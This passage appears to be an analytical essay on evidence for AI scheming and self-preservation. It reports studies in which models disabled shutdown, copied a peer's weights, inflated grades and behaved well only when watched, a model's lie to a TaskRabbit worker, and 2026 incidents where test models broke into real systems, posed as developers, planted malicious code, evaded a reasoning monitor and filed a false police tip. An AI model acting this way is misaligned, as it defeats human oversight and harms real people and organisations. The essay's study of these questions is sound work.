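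Summerfield and colleagues illustrate the lack of theory with an example about dessert. Suppose a prompt contains an instruction to recommend one dessert and a statement that another is better. The model may recommend the first on some runs and the second on others, and nobody would consider that a danger to humanity. Summerfield and colleagues regard many of the scheming results as formally equivalent to this, including those of models that waver between answering questions and shutting down, which differ only in having a more menacing cover story.

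This is a fair account of Gemini, which behaved consistently once the researchers ranked its instructions. It fits Grok 4 less well, because Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 97% of runs even after its prompt had said which instruction took priority. If a model recommended the wrong dessert that often under the same conditions, its developers would want to know why, and an agent that a company can't switch off is a more serious problem.

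The paper also compares a model to a skilled actor, who can play a gangster or an autocrat convincingly, and even improvise new scenes, without sharing the character's desires. The role doesn't predict how the actor will behave offstage either. The comparison fits the blackmail test, which has characters and a deadline, better than the shutdown test, which contains little except maths problems and a shutdown notice. It also depends on a clear boundary between acting and real life. An agent at a command line may have no such boundary, because the same command that disables a pretend shutdown script will disable a real one.

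Summerfield and colleagues do not rule out scheming. They say it may not even be unlikely in future models, and they want better methods because they take the risk seriously. They also admit that their analogy with chimps fails in one respect. Chimps' abilities stayed the same while researchers argued about them, whereas models' abilities are growing quickly, so a delay to add every possible control has a drawback.

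Some later studies include the controls the critics asked for. The role-swap benchmark in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* also has a neutral role, to check for ordinary caution about changing software. Across 23 models, the rate of self-serving reversals ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better, which leaves the most room to argue for either side. Longer reasoning reduced the bias. One Qwen model had a rate of 76.6% in its ordinary version and 33.2% in its reasoning version. If models tried to preserve themselves because they had worked out that it served their goals, more reasoning might be expected to strengthen the bias.

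*SchemeArena* (2026) varies the features of its scenarios separately. It also tests separately whether agents scheme of their own accord and whether they can scheme with guidance, a distinction Summerfield and colleagues had wanted researchers to make.

### Models that protect other models

In 2026 researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses turned from testing whether a model would protect itself to testing whether it would protect another model. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, an agent at a fictional company either grades a second model's work or manages the server that holds its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the agent does its job as instructed, the other model will be shut down or lose its weights. The agent learns from company files or stored memories how well the two have worked together, but it has no instruction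 to protect the other model.

All eight models in the study did so in some runs. They inflated grades, disabled shutdown mechanisms, copied weights to other servers, or behaved well only when they had reason to think someone was watching. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled its peer's shutdown in 99.7% of runs when the two had a good history. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the work, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of any task or goal.

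According to Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, the researchers offered several explanations. Models might be copying the way people protect loved ones and even strangers, or the results might reflect "something resembling AI solidarity". The Berkeley team's newsletter, *Agentic AI Weekly* (Berkeley RDI, 2026), calls peer-preservation a purely descriptive label that implies no genuine intent. It also says that models can "spontaneously develop their own goals", the kind of language Summerfield and colleagues warn against.

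An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested the solidarity explanation by replacing the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade, while keeping the history of cooperation the same. The four models in this comparison protected the person about as much as they protected the AI, so loyalty among machines is probably not the explanation. Confusion about instructions is also a poor explanation, because in 99% of the runs in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning trace included both an acknowledgement that it was going against its instructions and a justification for doing so.

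The replication confirmed that models protect peers more when the relationship is good, but some of its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original figures by more than 20 percentage points. The original team also got different results when it ran that model again. The 99.7% figure is therefore less reliable than the general pattern.

The same research contains strong evidence against a lasting survival drive. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in only 1% of runs when it had no peer, compared with 31% when it had one. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports even larger increases in a separate experiment, from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. A lasting survival drive should not depend so heavily on whether the prompt mentions a peer.

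Google DeepMind researchers had reached a compatible result in March 2026. They found that earlier cases of blackmail and shutdown resistance came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Kahn reports that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when the researchers left out such language. The researchers added that businesses almost never write such prompts.

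The Google DeepMind finding is compatible with the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, which had no goal-stressing language and still produced plenty of sabotage. The Google DeepMind finding concerns models that protect themselves, and on that point the two agree, since Gemini 3 Pro almost never resisted its own shutdown when alone. They would conflict only if someone took the Google DeepMind result to mean that an agent is safe as long as its prompt doesn't stress a goal. In the peer experiments, a record of past cooperation was enough to make agents disobey, and companies whose agents work together and remember it will routinely create such records.

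## The charge of hype and the incidents on real systems

Anthropic, which sells Claude, also published the best-known evidence that Claude might blackmail someone. Bender sees publishing such warnings as consistent with selling the product. In comments to the BBC that also appear in the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender called the warnings "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Bender thinks they hide present harms, including environmental damage and exploited labour.

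Bender also blames journalists. In *Correcting the Record*, Bender (2024) objected to an earlier BBC article about chatbot recipes, which had added the words "to give the AI" to a quotation from Bender about needing a well-defined research question. Bender had meant a question for a human scientist or engineer, but the added words made it a question for the software.

Outsiders can seldom check a company's motives. They can check what a company or a reporter left out, if someone has kept the transcript.

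### The TaskRabbit story

In 2023 OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 included a story about a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 couldn't solve it, so it asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold the story on television and in The New York Times as a sign that AI can already manipulate people.

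Quanta Magazine compared this version with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. Researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone to make an account with a captcha-solving service. They had given it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and they dealt with TaskRabbit on its behalf. When it lost track of the job halfway through, they reminded it that the worker could solve captchas. OpenAI's card mentioned neither the prompts nor the help. (Quanta's first version of the article also misdescribed how the humans had guided the model, and the magazine corrected it.)

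Once the researchers' role is included, GPT-4's only contribution to the plan is the lie. Quanta explains the lie as a likely continuation of the text, since the internet is full of complaints about captchas from people with poor sight. That may well be where the words came from, but it is still worth reporting that a model told a convenient lie in the middle of a task. This finding is much smaller than the one that alarmed Harari's audiences, and it has nothing to do with survival.

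Quanta suggests that OpenAI told the scarier version because it was excellent free publicity. This is plausible, though the magazine offers it as a guess, and a commercial motive doesn't make a finding false. Drug companies profit from successful trials too, and it makes sense to judge those trials by reading them. The blackmail study holds up better when read this way than the TaskRabbit story does, because Anthropic published its conditions along with its results. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Hubinger, who wrote that the team had kept the artificial nature of the test "extremely front-and-centre", and that researchers do not necessarily deserve the blame when others misread them. The press does deserve some of it, since the title of Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) didn't mention that the victim was fictional.

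Some of the evidence comes from groups with no models to sell. Palisade Research ran the shutdown tests, and university researchers found that models protect other models. The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models, keeps a public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which agents knowingly exceeded their instructions. Twenty-five of the cases involve both overreach and deception, and in five of those the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs in any of these cases.

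Some disclosures also seem unlikely to work as advertising. David Manheim, quoted in Zvi's *Claude 4 You*, asked readers to imagine that only one car company counted the people its cars killed or injured. That company would look very unsafe, and it would have the clearest incentive to bring the number down. The comparison is imperfect because a model that can break into a network can probably do other difficult work too, so disclosing the danger may attract customers in a way that a car company's death count would not. But if critics treat every admission as marketing, companies have a reason to admit less, and researchers lose information they need. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Fortune (2025) on the blackmail headlines, argued for transparency on those grounds.

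The other half of Bender's charge is that fear distracts people from present harms. Whether it does depends on how frightened people respond. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, took that summer's alarming reports as a reason to regulate aggressively, so in this case alarm did little to distract from the companies.

### Deception as an engineering problem

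Narayanan and Kapoor discount the alarm without relying on Bender's view of language. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are normal, which allows for enormous effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", which developers should deal with before and after release. Bender could hardly put it that way, because she thinks language models have no intentions, and a system without intentions cannot deceive anyone in the ordinary sense. Narayanan and Kapoor care less about what a model is than about whether people can find and contain its faults.

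The essay came out a month before the blackmail headlines, and neither author appears to have commented directly on the blackmail or shutdown reports since. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their most important essays, which runs to August 2026, has no title on either subject.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about catastrophe on the idea of a "speculative risk", where nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intent, in the same category. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events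 will unfold and more observation is unlikely to remove it.

This affects how governments should weigh the danger. A standard calculation multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability, so a 10% chance of a disaster counts a tenth as much as a certain one. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a sound way to get the 10%, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to derive it from.

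The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, disputes the distinction. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. Someone with perfect foresight would put either risk at 0% or 100%, but everyone else has to use judgement. The group also recalls early March 2020, when some people thought predictions of a global coronavirus outbreak were too speculative to worry about because they rested on unproven assumptions. It objects that people who are very unsure about a danger end up acting as if they were sure of safety.

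The reply succeeds in challenging the distinction between the two kinds of risk, which does look like one of degree, but it is less successful as a criticism of what Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to do. The AI Futures Project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly recommend neglecting speculative risks. Their preferred measures would also help against misaligned systems, because they want to rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as secure infrastructure, limited access and monitoring. For example, a mail filter that catches a fraudulent message works whether a criminal or a misaligned agent sent it. In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, in May 2026, they again argued for this kind of resilience, in preference to restricting which models companies may release. That essay deals with misuse by people and barely covers models that misbehave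 unasked.

A deeper disagreement is about how capable the systems will become. The AI Futures Project thinks outside defences are valuable while AI is near the human level. Against a far more capable system, it thinks, relying on them would be like relying on a secure web connection when a national intelligence service is after you. It would rather make sure that the system is not an enemy in the first place.

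### When the exercise was real

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had entered its systems, apparently using language models. The following week OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible and had done it during a test. Newport (2026) collected the headlines in *Did OpenAI’s New Model “Go Rogue”?*, including an Associated Press story that invoked *The Terminator*, and explained that OpenAI had been running the models on a collection of 869 hacking scenarios. As in the TaskRabbit case, humans had set the task. But the models broke into a real company, after escaping an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

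OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. The company published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, and in September it added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis. In each case a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a piece of hidden information. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. No prompt specified which systems were off limits.

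The models behaved differently from one another once they reached real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped. When Anthropic re-ran that model from points in the same transcript, it usually carried on, so it may have been luck that it stopped the first time.

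All this suggests that the models were pursuing their assigned tasks. Anthropic found no other goal in any of the incidents, and no attempt to hide evidence. In the three it disclosed in July, no model copied itself elsewhere. This is fairly weak evidence against a survival drive, because nobody had threatened to shut the models down, and the machines they worked from had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, so they probably had nothing to copy. The fourth incident is stronger evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found that it could not reach its target, tried eight times to abort the exercise, and broke into outside systems after failing to abort it. Ending the exercise would presumably have ended that run of the model too, and a system determined to survive would not keep trying to do that.

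The Mythos 5 case lends some support to the reasoning behind Hinton's subgoals. To publish its package, the model needed an account, which required an email address. It thought it needed a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Unlike the person fetching coffee in Mitchell's example, it tried to raise money to complete its task, which was to fetch a hidden file. It gave up the search and found a free email provider instead, so it came nowhere near seeking all the world's resources, but the subgoal of finding money arose from the task alone, without anyone telling the model to pursue it.

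Mythos 5 also wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, which seems to fit the role-play reading perfectly. In July Anthropic took such statements largely at face value. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, reasoning that the models had believed what the prompt told them. In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Bender's argument about meaning, whatever its other limits, gave the company a reason to avoid that mistake.

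Several experiments changed Anthropic's mind. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said this of 1% of them. The researchers then returned to the point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and planted clearer evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the new evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of runs.

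An actor who suspects that a prop gun is loaded stops the scene, but Mythos 5 mostly kept going when it suspected that the systems were real and stopped when it was certain. Its talk of a simulation was therefore a poor guide to what would restrain it. Another result fits the critics' view better. When the researchers reminded the model which systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. A text predictor that continues in the direction of the preceding text would be expected to behave in roughly this way without wanting anything.

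Bender does not appear to have commented on these incidents, and the list of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays includes none about them. Other sceptics objected mainly to the vocabulary. Marcus's (2026) *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who granted that OpenAI's agents "did unexpectedly bad things" but rejected a viral account that described them as secret civilisations. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* also cautioned reporters about humanlike language. A commentary in Fortune (2026) said the phrase "going rogue" is convenient for the companies because it hides human responsibility. The programmer Simon Willison, cited in a Northeastern University article (2026), thought the real scandal was that the developers had not been watching their models.

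Anthropic's two reports don't fit the charge of hype neatly. Anthropic began by blaming a misconfigured test, which is an unlikely way to advertise a frighteningly powerful product. In the September report, it does shift some of the blame from the set-up to the model, as one would expect from the Fortune commentary, and it cites the incidents in support of slowing frontier development, a policy it favours. But it also admits that its training and pre-release checks fell short. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, which should be more informative than guesses about motive.

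The incidents only partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's views. Anthropic thinks none of this would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and the repository removed the malicious package within an hour. Both points fit Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on outside defences. But they had also predicted that a system with poor judgement would fail in less critical settings before anyone trusted it with more, and here the harm happened during the testing itself. Not every outside defence would have worked, either. Anthropic tried a monitor that reads reasoning traces, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the trace led it to treat the targets as simulated.

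The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* quotes the institute as reporting "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organizations". According to a column by Olson, the Anthropic model could not solve a security challenge by normal means, so it invented identities and posed as software developers to win the trust of an open-source project's maintainers, then tried to insert malicious code. The institute said that deception had "emerged as a byproduct" of the model attempting a difficult task. Using false identities is plainly role-play, but the maintainers the model was trying to fool were real people.

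In October Anthropic disclosed more cases, in which models had exploited flaws in outside servers or worked around restrictions to reach data offered only for a fee. Another involved no hacking. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5 the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and that one page had a police form for tips about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logins, purchases and personal data but not submitting forms. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

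Haiku 4.5 was playing a witness, and nothing suggests that it wanted anything from the police. The role-play reading explains its behaviour very well, but it would not have helped an investigator who followed up the tip. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems in January, before Mitchell's warning about role-playing systems with real access appeared in Quanta Magazine in the spring. Anthropic did not find out about the January incident until August.
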